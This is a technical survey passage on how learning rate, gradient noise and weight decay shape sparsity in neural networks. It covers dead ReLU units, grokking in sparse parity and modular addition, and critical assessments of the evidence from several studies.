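Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that sparsity improves generalisation. With small steps, the early and middle layers of their deep networks stayed close to their random starting weights, as in the lazy regime. These networks may have generalised poorly because they learned few useful features, and their lack of sparsity may have been a side effect. Large steps can also simplify a network too much. In a small regression task, even larger steps left the network unable to fit all the training points.

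Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found a similar pattern across many datasets and architectures. Large learning rates produced sparser activations and networks that kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of their units or filters. The networks also relied less on misleading cues, such as a water background in pictures of waterbirds. The researchers emphasise the role of confident mistakes on examples that contradict the cue. If these mistakes also contribute to the sparsity, noise may not be the only link between large steps and sparse networks.

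### Noise and step size in diagonal networks

In diagonal linear networks, smaller starting weights lead to sparser solutions, and noise has a similar effect. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove for a continuous-time model of SGD that, with high probability, training ends where noise-free training would have ended from smaller starting weights. A starting weight αᵢ has the effective value

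αᵢ·exp(−2·η·cᵢ·A)

where cᵢ is the average square of input i and A is the area under the training-loss curve. If 2·η·cᵢ·A is 2.3, a starting weight of 0.1 has the effect of 0.01. The more slowly the loss falls, the larger A becomes and the sparser the solution. In simulations with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, of which five were nonzero in the target, SGD found solutions that generalised better than those of full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

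*Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (Nacson and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of large steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that large steps can lead to sparse solutions without any noise in special cases, such as when the inputs have a nonzero mean. In their own experiments, full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally did not reach the sparsest solution.

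Large steps can make full-batch gradient descent worse at finding sparse solutions. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which networks with 30 coefficients were trained on 20 examples of a target with three nonzero coefficients. Larger steps lowered SGD's test loss but raised that of full-batch gradient descent.

Their theory gives a reason. Finite steps reduce the effective starting weight most for coefficients with larger squared slopes during training. A smaller effective starting weight acts as a heavier penalty on its coefficient. The solution is sparse in the right places only if the penalties are fairly even. Suppose that the three nonzero coefficients in the target equal 1, the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the network starts at zero. The expected squared slopes at the first step are then:

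| Examples per step | Coefficients in the target | Other coefficients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SGD) | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 20 (full batch) | 1.2 | 0.15 | 8 |

Averaging over all 20 examples removes most of the noise, so the slopes are much larger for the coefficients the network needs than for the others, and the needed coefficients are penalised more heavily. Using one example at a time leaves more noise, which spreads the penalty more evenly across the coefficients.

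### ReLU units that never fire

A ReLU unit can stop learning while its weights are still large. This happens when its weighted sum, including the bias, is negative on every training input, and the unit is then called dead. Its output is always zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero. The ReLU's slope is also zero for negative inputs, so the gradient for its incoming weights and bias is zero too.

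One large step can switch off a unit. For example, suppose a unit computes u·ReLU(w·x + b) with u = 1, w = 0.5 and b = 0, and the training inputs 1 and 2 have correct answers 0.1 and 0.2. The unit outputs 0.5 and 1. For the squared-error loss, the average slope is 1.0 with respect to w and 0.6 with respect to b. A step with η = 0.1 brings both outputs closer to the correct answers. A step with η = 0.5 gives w = 0 and b = −0.3, so the weighted sum is −0.3 for both inputs, and the unit outputs 0 and has no gradient. With u = 1, w = 0.1 and b = 0 would have fitted both examples.

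The outgoing weight is still 0.75 after this step, so a count based on norms would still include the unit as active. Weight decay can shrink the remaining weights, but if it also applies to b, it doesn't revive the unit, because it shrinks w and b in proportion and the weighted sum stays negative. The unit can fire again if its inputs change, either through new training data or, in a deeper network, through changes in earlier layers.

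Gradient noise may also favour ReLU units that rarely fire. When a unit outputs zero on an example, that example adds no noise to the unit's weight updates. The noise can therefore shrink either because the unit's weights become small or because it fires on fewer examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units on 12 points and found that it became simpler because more of the units' outputs were zero, while the weights did not go to zero.

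### When training needs the lost units again

A dead unit does little harm if the remaining units can do the task and the task stays the same. If the task changes, the network may need the unit again. Suppose the correct answers in the last example change from 0.1 and 0.2 to 1 and 2. A working unit could learn them with u = w = 1 and b = 0, but the dead unit still outputs 0 and has no gradient.

Changing targets are normal in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines this with DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari video games. The paper defines a unit as dormant if its average activation, relative to the rest of its layer, is at or below a threshold τ. Because this definition uses activations, a dormant unit can have large weights. The percentage of dormant units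 rose steadily during training.

The study interprets the rise as a growing failure to use the network's capacity. This could plausibly slow later learning, but a rising percentage alone doesn't establish that the agent performed worse because of it. The same measurement in a network trained on a fixed dataset might only mean that the network is larger than its task requires.

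## Sparse parity: a few units take over as test accuracy jumps

In the sparse parity task, the number of units a network needs for its predictions falls sharply at about the time its test accuracy jumps. Each input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter. Merrill and colleagues took the task from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) and used it to study what happens to individual units during grokking.

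In the experiment, each input has 40 bits, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. If these are the first three, an input that starts 1, −1, −1 has the answer 1, and flipping any one of the three changes the answer to −1. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40, and the product of any wrong three has no correlation with the answer, even if two of the three are right.

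### The fall in the active-unit count

Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU units and a single output, whose sign is the network's answer. The training set had 1,000 examples drawn at random from about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. They used SGD with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. They trained the network five times, with different training examples and starting weights each time but the same 100 test inputs.

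The loss was the hinge loss, which for an answer y and output f(x) is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

The hinge loss on an example is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. An example with a correct but smaller output still contributes to the gradient, so training doesn't stop when training accuracy reaches 100%. If the loss is zero on every example, only weight decay changes the weights. It shrinks the outputs until some fall below 1 again, and the gradient from those examples then acts on the units that can increase their outputs.

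The networks reached 100% training accuracy while their test accuracy was still near the 50% expected from guessing. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%. (A perfect score on 100 random inputs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.)

The active-unit count is the number of top-ranked units, by size of incoming weights, needed to reproduce the full network's answers. With a single output, an answer changes only if the sum of the units' contributions changes sign. If three units, in order of rank, contribute 3, −0.5 and 0.4 on some input, the total is 2.9, which has the same sign as 3, so the top unit alone gives the same answer. The same set of units has to work for every input considered.

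The number of active units fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. Three of the five networks ended with 6 active units and the other two with 8. An observer could detect the fall using only the training inputs. Merrill and colleagues saw the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001 and in a version of the task with four relevant bits.

They attribute the fall to weight decay, which dominates once the training loss is close to zero. Timings from Leon (2026), who repeated the task with the same training settings in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, fit this explanation. Averaged over 20 runs, his unmodified network reached 100% training accuracy at epoch 70 and 100% test accuracy at epoch 137, about 2,100 steps later. At a decay of 0.1% per step, a unit that receives no gradient from the loss shrinks to about 12% of its original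 norm in that time, and its potential contribution to the output falls to less than 2% of its original value.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* gives further evidence that weight decay controls how long grokking takes on sparse parity. Across a fourfold range of learning rates, the time to grokking varied about fourfold, but the total weight norm at grokking varied by only about 3%. That norm did depend on the amount of training data. As with modular arithmetic, these results point to weight decay as the cause of the delay but not to sparsification in particular.

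### The units that win

Merrill and colleagues then traced the units' norms back through training. They compared the six or eight units left in the final active subnetwork with all the other units and with a random set of the same size. The average norms of the three sets were similar until shortly before test accuracy jumped. The norms of the subnetwork's units then grew rapidly, while those of most other units decayed towards zero.

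Plots of individual units show that the units that dominated the network when it had just fitted the training data grew slightly before the jump and then died out. The units that eventually took over were inactive during that period and grew very quickly afterwards. The researchers also measured how often each set of units, on its own, gave the same test answers as the full network. Around the jump, the units that took over came to reproduce the full network's answers, while the remaining units agreed with it less often.

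They describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalises. The growth law and weight decay together could explain this competition, since a unit shrinks once other units have removed the error it could have reduced.

Part of the result follows from how the researchers selected the units. They picked units with large incoming weights at the end of training, so these units must have grown relative to the others at some point. They also picked just enough units to reproduce the network's final predictions, so these units were certain to match the full network at the end of training on the inputs used to select them. The informative findings are that the growth came late, that it coincided with the jump in test accuracy, and that so few units were enough.

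The timing does not establish that the growth of a few units caused the network to generalise. Merrill and colleagues believe that these units come to control the predictions because they grow, which is plausible, but they did not intervene on the units during training. Something else, such as a change in which inputs the units respond to, could have caused both the growth and the jump in test accuracy. The experiment also doesn't show whether these units could have learned the task without the other 992 or 994. Testing that would require retraining them alone from their starting weights, as in lottery-ticket experiments.

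The dense subnetwork may also do more than memorise. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition and division. Before grokking, test accuracy was near zero for division but well above chance for addition. Accuracy on addition matched the share of test sums whose swapped version (b + a for a + b) was in the training set. They suggest the network had learned that order doesn't matter in addition before it learned to add.

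### How few units parity needs

Merrill and colleagues noticed that six and eight are also the sizes of two networks that one can construct by hand for this task. The eight-unit network has one unit for each of the eight possible patterns of the three relevant bits. The unit for the pattern (1, −1, −1), for instance, computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 1)

When the input matches a unit's pattern, the unit's weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2. For every other input the sum is zero or negative, so the unit outputs zero. Each unit's outgoing weight is +½ if the product of the bits in its pattern is 1 and −½ if it is −1, so the network outputs 1 or −1. A network for k relevant bits needs 2ᵏ such units.

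The six-unit network keeps the four units for the patterns with product 1, but subtracts 2 instead of 1 inside the ReLU, so each outputs 1 on its own pattern. Their outgoing weights are +10. The other two units have outgoing weights of −1 and cover the other four patterns, two each. Each of these two units also outputs 3 on one pattern with product 1, but the network's output there is 10 − 3 = 7, which still has the right sign.

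A still smaller network has four units. It uses only the sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3:

f = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

For these four values of X, the output is −1, 1, −1 and 1, which equals the product of the three bits in each case. The constant 1 counts as a unit whose incoming weights are zero. If the output layer has its own constant, three units are enough. Barak and colleagues give k as the minimum number of ReLU units for a parity of k bits.

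Training therefore did not find the sparsest solution in any of the five runs, so one can't explain the result by saying that training finds the smallest network that fits. Barak and colleagues often succeeded in training ReLU networks with only k units on parity, provided the batches had at least 16 examples, so the runs did not miss the four-unit solution because gradient descent fails in tiny networks. A wide network that shrinks during training evidently reaches a different solution.

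Weight decay may be the reason, because it penalises the eight-unit network slightly less than the four-unit one. Each unit's penalty is the length of its incoming weight vector, including the constant, times the size of its outgoing weight. In the eight-unit network, that is 2 × ½ = 1 per unit, or 8 in total. In the four-unit network, the total is 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9. Both networks output exactly ±1, so the hinge loss is zero for both. The difference in penalty doesn't explain why three of the runs ended with six units.

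Merrill and colleagues' link between the trained networks and the constructions is only a guess based on the unit counts. Six or eight units could also form a different arrangement, such as one in which several units share a direction. The counting method could also miss the four-unit solution. If the ranking ignores the constants bᵢ, the unit that supplies the constant 1 ranks last, below hundreds of idle units with tiny incoming weights. Removing that unit would change the answers, so the method would count the idle units ranked above it too, giving a total far higher than four.

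### Progress before the jump

The weights in these runs change in a useful way even while test accuracy is flat. Barak and colleagues studied this mainly in networks that received new random examples at every step and so could not memorise them. Error stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped quickly.

Two results count against the idea that SGD finds the right bits by random search. None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, whereas random search would sometimes do so. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network received.

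Barak and colleagues explain the progress by a small difference in the gradient. Take a single ReLU unit whose incoming weights are all 1, with the loss −y·(output). The average slope with respect to weight i is

−average of y·xᵢ·(1 if the unit fires, 0 if not)

If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels because xᵢ² = 1, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits, which is usually less correlated with whether the unit fires. With five bits, two of them relevant, the slope is −0.1875 for the relevant weights and 0.0625 for the others, so gradient descent raises the relevant weights three times as fast as it lowers the rest. Noise hides this difference in a small batch, but the difference builds up over many steps. With three relevant bits, the symmetry of this particular starting point cancels the signal, and the unit needs a nonzero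 constant bᵢ to break it.

The error stays flat because the relevant weights have to outweigh the combined effect of all the irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering a separate group of inputs with one relevant bit. Suppose there are three groups of 100 bits and all weights start at 1. With infinitely small steps on the average gradient, only the three relevant weights change. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so their common value is 1/(1 − t) at time t. Treating the sum of the irrelevant bits as normally distributed gives these error rates:

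| Time t | Relevant weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 100 | close to 0% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but the error has barely changed. The weights grow slowly at first and then explosively, as in the growth law with κ above 2.

In networks without this special form, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This number rose steadily during the plateau, faster than if the weights had moved at random. They call such a quantity a hidden progress measure.

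This is compatible with the finding that the winners' norms looked ordinary until shortly before the jump, because a unit can become more sensitive to some inputs without its norm changing. Suppose a unit has 40 incoming weights of size 0.1. If the three weights on the relevant bits double and the other 37 shrink by 13%, the norm stays about the same, even though the unit is now twice as sensitive to the relevant bits.

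Barak and colleagues also tested whether wide networks learn faster because they are more likely to contain a lucky unit. They trained networks of up to three million units, with 1,000 runs at each width. If each unit had an independent chance of success, a network with ten times as many units should learn about ten times as fast. However, the time to success levelled off beyond a moderate width. The main benefit of width was fewer exceptionally slow runs.

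When they trained on a fixed set of examples instead, grokking appeared only for intermediate amounts of data. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together, and with too little the network never learned the rule. Stronger weight decay let networks generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped them from learning at all.

Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, studied the memorisation period using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another. During overfitting, the main patterns in this matrix were spurious features that did not generalise. Later, they aligned with the relevant bits. This supports the view that the network changes which inputs it uses as test accuracy jumps, but it does not show how many units are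 involved.

### Later reports of inactive units

Two later studies looked for inactive units in other tasks, but neither is a clean replication. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, many units became inactive as the network grokked. The network had four hidden layers of 48 units and was trained to sort 8-by-8 grids of magnetic spins into four energy classes. The researchers multiplied the usual starting weights by seven to produce grokking.

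They show the loss of units in diagrams of the network, and they measure the share of weights between successive hidden layers that are smaller than 0.01. This share rose during grokking, most strongly in the deeper layers, and changed little afterwards. With the enlarged starting weights and no weight decay, the network did not generalise, and its test accuracy stayed at about 55%. In another run without weight decay, the network neither became sparser nor grokked. But that run also used ordinary starting weights, which suppress grokking in this task even with weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of decay.

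In the same study, however, a network could generalise on this task without losing units. The researchers added dropout, which sets a random share of the units' outputs to zero at each training step. When that share was above about 5%, training and test accuracy rose at roughly the same time, and the number of significant units stayed roughly constant.

*Tracing the Path to Grokking*, which trained a network with 256 ReLU units on addition modulo 53, is harder to use because its account of inactive units is inconsistent. Its section on unit activity reports the pattern described earlier, in which the number of inactive units falls during memorisation and later rises. The introduction also describes an increase as a sign that grokking is coming, but the abstract and conclusion describe a decrease during generalisation.

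The section on unit activity also links an earlier minimum in the percentage to an earlier onset of grokking, which suggests that the percentage starts rising before test accuracy does. The two versions would be compatible if the percentage started rising only after test accuracy did. The section is more specific than the abstract, so its version is more likely to be right. The paper also doesn't specify whether units counted as inactive are inactive on every input or only on some. Until someone clears this up, the study is weak evidence for sparsification during grokking.

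Leon measured the active-unit count in the same way as Merrill and colleagues, so his results are the easiest to compare with theirs. He tested several mechanisms modelled on the brain in different combinations. One of them, homeostasis, adjusts each unit's firing threshold so that the unit fires on about 12% of the examples. Another keeps only the largest 35% of the incoming weights.

| Mechanisms in use | Perfect test accuracy at epoch | Final active-unit count |
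|---|---|---|
| All except inhibition and decorrelation | 17 | 7 |
| All except gain and homeostasis | 36 | 24 |
| All except threshold and homeostasis | 38 | 6 |
| Only gain and homeostasis | 66 | 7 |

Leon concludes that grokking speeds up when a small effective subnetwork forms. But the networks in the top and bottom rows ended with about the same number of active units, and one took almost four times as long as the other to generalise. The two in the middle were about equally fast but ended with very different counts. The final count is a poor guide to how quickly a network generalises, although the way the count changes during training might be a better one.

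Leon also reports the share of dead units, which averaged 71% in the fifteen fastest combinations and was close to zero in the fifteen slowest. He counts a unit as dead only if its average output is at most 10⁻¹². A unit that weight decay has made negligible can still output more than that, so a low share of dead units doesn't mean that the network depends on all its units.

### Fewer units or fewer inputs

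If a network with fewer units generalises better because it is simpler, we should be able to express this with a standard argument from learning theory. Few networks can be described in a small number of bits, so it is unlikely that any of them will fit many random examples by luck.

For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its error rate on n random examples is lower than its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). There are at most 2^C networks with a description of C bits. The chance that this happens for any of them is therefore at most 2^C·e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a bound for a network that fits all its training examples. With 95% confidence, its test error is at most

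√((C·ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For a network with no training errors, a similar argument gives a tighter bound, (C·ln 2 + ln 20)/n, because a network with true error ε has at most an e^(−εn) chance of fitting all n examples.

In the network of Merrill and colleagues, each unit has 40 incoming weights, a constant and an outgoing weight, which makes 42 numbers. Suppose that one can round each number to 8 bits and the network still fits the training data. A thousand units then take 336,000 bits, and six units take 2,016. If the six units read only the three relevant bits, each has five numbers, for a total of 240 bits. Another 14 bits are needed to specify which three of the 40 inputs they read. With n = 1,000, the bounds are:

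| Network | Description in bits | Bound on test error | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, each reading all 40 inputs | 336,000 | 10.8 | 233 |
| 6 units, each reading all 40 inputs | 2,016 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 6 units, each reading the 3 relevant inputs | 254 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The bounds in the top two rows are useless because an error rate can't exceed 1 and guessing already achieves 0.5. Removing 994 of the 1,000 units makes the description much shorter, but the bound falls below 0.5 only when the remaining units also ignore the 37 irrelevant inputs.

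Once a network's output depends on only three input bits, the bound is the same whether the network has six units or a thousand. Three bits can form eight patterns, each with two possible answers, so the network computes one of 2⁸ = 256 functions. Specifying the function takes 8 bits, and specifying which three inputs it uses takes another 14. The bound for these 22 bits is 0.10, or 0.02 in the sharper version.

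These are upper limits, so a network can generalise well even if its bound is useless. The trained networks also may not meet the condition in the bottom row of the table. Merrill and colleagues counted units but did not report how strongly the units that took over still responded to irrelevant bits. One small remaining weight on an irrelevant bit would do no harm, but many together could change the network's answer.

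In a related experiment, Leon kept only the 14,000 largest of the 40,000 incoming weights and updated the selection every ten epochs. With no other mechanism, the network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 43 instead of 137. This would be expected if ignoring irrelevant inputs is the important step. But the rule ranks all the weights in the layer together, so it can also cut off whole units, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

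## Modular addition: each unit keeps one frequency

A network that learns addition modulo p can become very sparse in frequency while keeping its units in use. Its weights and outputs are made up of waves of different frequencies, and test accuracy jumps while the network is losing some of these frequencies. In the parity experiments, test accuracy jumped as a few units became dominant.

### Adding with cosines

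Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours. 5 + 4 is 9, which is two hours past a full turn, so the answer is 2. A cosine that repeats every seven steps ignores full turns in the same way, since cos(2π·9/7) equals cos(2π·2/7). A network can therefore add a and b by giving each possible answer c the score

cos(w·(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p

where the whole number k is the frequency. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

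| Frequencies added up | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38 with one frequency, but leads every other answer by 3.5 with all three. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 add nothing new, because their cosines equal those of 3, 2 and 1 at whole numbers. An odd modulus p therefore has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, or 11 for p = 23 and 56 for p = 113.

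The network receives a and b as separate symbols, so it has to combine them. Three identities from trigonometry show how:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The first two require the network to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. The third is only a weighted sum, with cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed weights in the output layer.

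### The method inside a transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units that had grokked addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs using AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. The network fitted the training pairs early, and test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

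The trained network relied on five of the 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, but with frequency 35 it scores −0.99. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the five in the outputs lowered it by 70%. Four more runs with different starting weights learned the same method, using three or four frequencies each.

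Most units also specialised. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the unit's output, so hundreds of units shared five frequencies. The parity networks, by contrast, were left with only six or eight units, although Nanda and colleagues did not measure how many units stayed active in the modular addition network.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

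Once they knew which frequencies the final network used, Nanda and colleagues computed two further losses at earlier points in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies and a constant in the outputs. For the excluded loss, they removed only the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing these frequencies should barely harm memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, but a network that uses those five to add should fail.

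These losses divide the run into three phases. The name of the second phase refers to a circuit, which is a part of a network that computes an identifiable function.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

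Test performance jumps during cleanup. The training and test losses are both flat during circuit formation, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network's answers to the training pairs increasingly depend on the five frequencies.

The sum of squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. The Gini coefficient of the sizes of the frequency components in the weights rose sharply during cleanup, so by this measure most of the sparsification in frequency happened as the test loss fell.

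In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without regularisation did not grok, though those of Power and colleagues and of Gromov did. Dropout led to grokking in all three runs when it turned off 20% of the units at each step, and in all three at 50%. An L1 penalty, which favours exact zeros, never did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty makes the network sparser in units and therefore less sparse in frequency. If they are right, sparsity in units prevented the sparsity in frequency that the network needed to generalise. They tried only three L1 strengths (1, 10 and 100), so a weaker penalty might have worked.

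The dropout networks also suggest that generalisation does not require frequency sparsity. They reached more than 99% test accuracy, but the Gini coefficient of their embedding, the weights that encode the input numbers, was only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to store information redundantly.

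### One frequency per unit, with every unit in use

The pattern is clearer in the two-layer network of He and colleagues, which they trained on all 529 pairs for p = 23. Each of its 512 ReLU units converged to one frequency, and the units stayed similar in magnitude. Each unit was therefore sparse in frequency, but the layer as a whole used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer used five of 56.

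Their analysis gives a reason for the units to stay. Suppose that a unit has incoming weights cos(wj + φ) and outgoing weights cos(wj + 2φ), where j runs over the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. If the unit squares its weighted sum, it adds the following to the score of answer c:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2·cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the score that the network needs. The other two are errors that depend on φ. They cancel when the layer adds up units of the same frequency that are similar in size and have phases spread evenly around the circle. Removing some of these units, or letting a few dominate, can upset the cancellation.

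The factor in front depends on a − b, so each frequency contributes strongly to some pairs and weakly to others. With all three frequencies, the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 change to 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for the answers 1 and 3, and −0.5 for the rest. The false peaks at 1 and 3 are at twice each input, because 8 and 10 equal 1 and 3 modulo 7. Measured from the −0.5 baseline, they are half as high as the true peak, so the right answer still has the highest score.

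He and colleagues built networks of 128 units by hand to test the value of varied frequencies and phases. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and nearly zero with all 11. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from random guessing.

The ReLU can replace the square because ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2. Across units with evenly spread phases, the z part cancels, and |z| behaves much like z². When the researchers replaced the ReLU in a trained network with |z|, z² or z⁴, accuracy across all pairs stayed at 100%. With z or z³, it fell to about 4%, the level of guessing.

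Training with the square function from the start often went badly. A few units with well-aligned phases grew much faster than the others and came to dominate the output, as the growth law of Kunin and colleagues would suggest for squaring units. The activation function, as well as the task, thus affects whether the layer ends up relying on a few units.

### How one frequency wins

A unit with random starting weights contains every frequency. To explain why one of them comes to dominate, He and colleagues analysed squaring units with very small starting weights. For a given frequency, let α be the size of its wave in the unit's incoming weights and β its size in the outgoing weights. The misalignment D is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase, so it is zero for the unit in the formula above. Training on all pairs then gives

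rate of growth of α = 2p·α·β·cos D

rate of growth of β = p·α²·cos D

These equations don't include the other frequencies, so while the weights are small, the competition depends only on how fast each frequency grows on its own. If D is more than 90°, cos D is negative and the wave shrinks at first, but training also turns the two phases towards alignment. Most of this turning happens early. If α and β start equal, sin D is 14 times smaller by the time β has doubled, so a misalignment that started at 60° has fallen below 4°.

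The early delay is still decisive, because growth accelerates. Suppose two frequencies start with the same α and β, but one is aligned and the other is misaligned by 60°. When the aligned one has grown 100-fold, the misaligned one has grown about ninefold. A frequency's contribution to the output scales with α²·β, so the misaligned frequency contributes less than 0.1% as much as the aligned one.

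He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a unit start with the same magnitude, the unit will very probably keep the one with the smallest misalignment. Their simulations show that a larger starting magnitude also makes a frequency more likely to be kept. They call this a "lottery ticket mechanism", but it involves none of the pruning and retraining that the term usually implies.

Competition between frequencies alone makes a unit more concentrated on one frequency but doesn't remove the others, since they also grow once they are aligned. The theory covers less for ReLU units. It shows that a unit that starts with one frequency approximately keeps it, developing only small components at multiples of that frequency.

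### Grokking while the weights still grow

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained the ReLU network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. They tracked the IPR of the units' weights and the average length of the units' weight vectors.

Memorisation lasted until about step 2,200. The network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image (b + a for a + b) was also in the training set. Around step 1,000 it got these right and the other training pairs wrong. At the end of this stage, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was about 70%. The test accuracy came from the network's symmetry rather than from generalisation. The network adds the two inputs' contributions before applying the ReLU, so it gives a pair and its mirror image the same answer, and about 72% of test pairs can be expected to have their mirror image in the training set. The network got the remaining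 test pairs wrong.

By then, each unit already had a leading frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. He and colleagues call this a "perturbed Fourier solution".

In the first generalisation stage, from about step 2,200 to step 10,000, the test loss fell sharply and test accuracy approached 100%. The leading frequency in each unit kept growing while the others faded, so the IPR rose. The total norm also rose. He and colleagues explain this as a balance between the loss gradient, which enlarges the leading frequencies, and weight decay, which prunes the others.

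The second generalisation stage began around step 10,000. The training loss was close to zero, so weight decay dominated and the norm fell. Test accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

Most of the generalisation therefore came while the total norm was increasing, so a falling norm cannot have caused it in this run. Sparsification in frequency remains a possible cause, because its timing matches. This makes the run more informative than experiments in which the norm and the number of active parts fall together.

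The result differs from that of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformer's weights shrank in both phases after memorisation. Weaker decay may be the reason. At each step, AdamW's weight decay shrinks weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. This was 0.001 for the transformer, and 0.0002 for the two-layer network if He and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, as in their other experiments. At that rate, decay would shrink a frequency with no loss gradient to about a fifth of its size between steps 2,200 and 10,000. That is enough to account for much of the pruning, but slow enough for useful frequencies to grow despite the decay.

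### Circuit efficiency

The pruning of losing frequencies does not explain why training favours the solution that generalises, since the network already answers every training pair correctly after memorisation. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger outputs for the same weight norm. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct answer's output grows relative to the others, so training keeps pushing for larger outputs, while weight decay penalises large weights. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, which can produce the same outputs with a smaller weight norm.

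As before, let a circuit's output be proportional to its norm raised to the power κ. With κ = 2, the decay penalty is proportional to the size of the output. If the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the generalising one for the same output, its penalty is four times as large. For an output of 10, the penalty is then 40 units for the memorising circuit and 10 for the generalising one. Each unit of output that training moves from the memorising circuit to the generalising one reduces the total penalty by 3 units without changing the training answers.

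In their simplified model, a circuit's penalty grows as its output to the power 2/κ, so κ determines whether the less efficient memorising circuit vanishes or only shrinks. When κ is 2 or more, the lowest-penalty solution for a given total output drops the memorising circuit completely. When κ is 1.2, as in their simulation, it keeps both circuits, and the memorising circuit produces an eighth as much output as the generalising one.

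The simulation contained two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other correct only on the training inputs, and gradient descent learned how strongly to use each. Grokking appeared when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. The test loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell along with the training loss when both tables were equally fast to learn.

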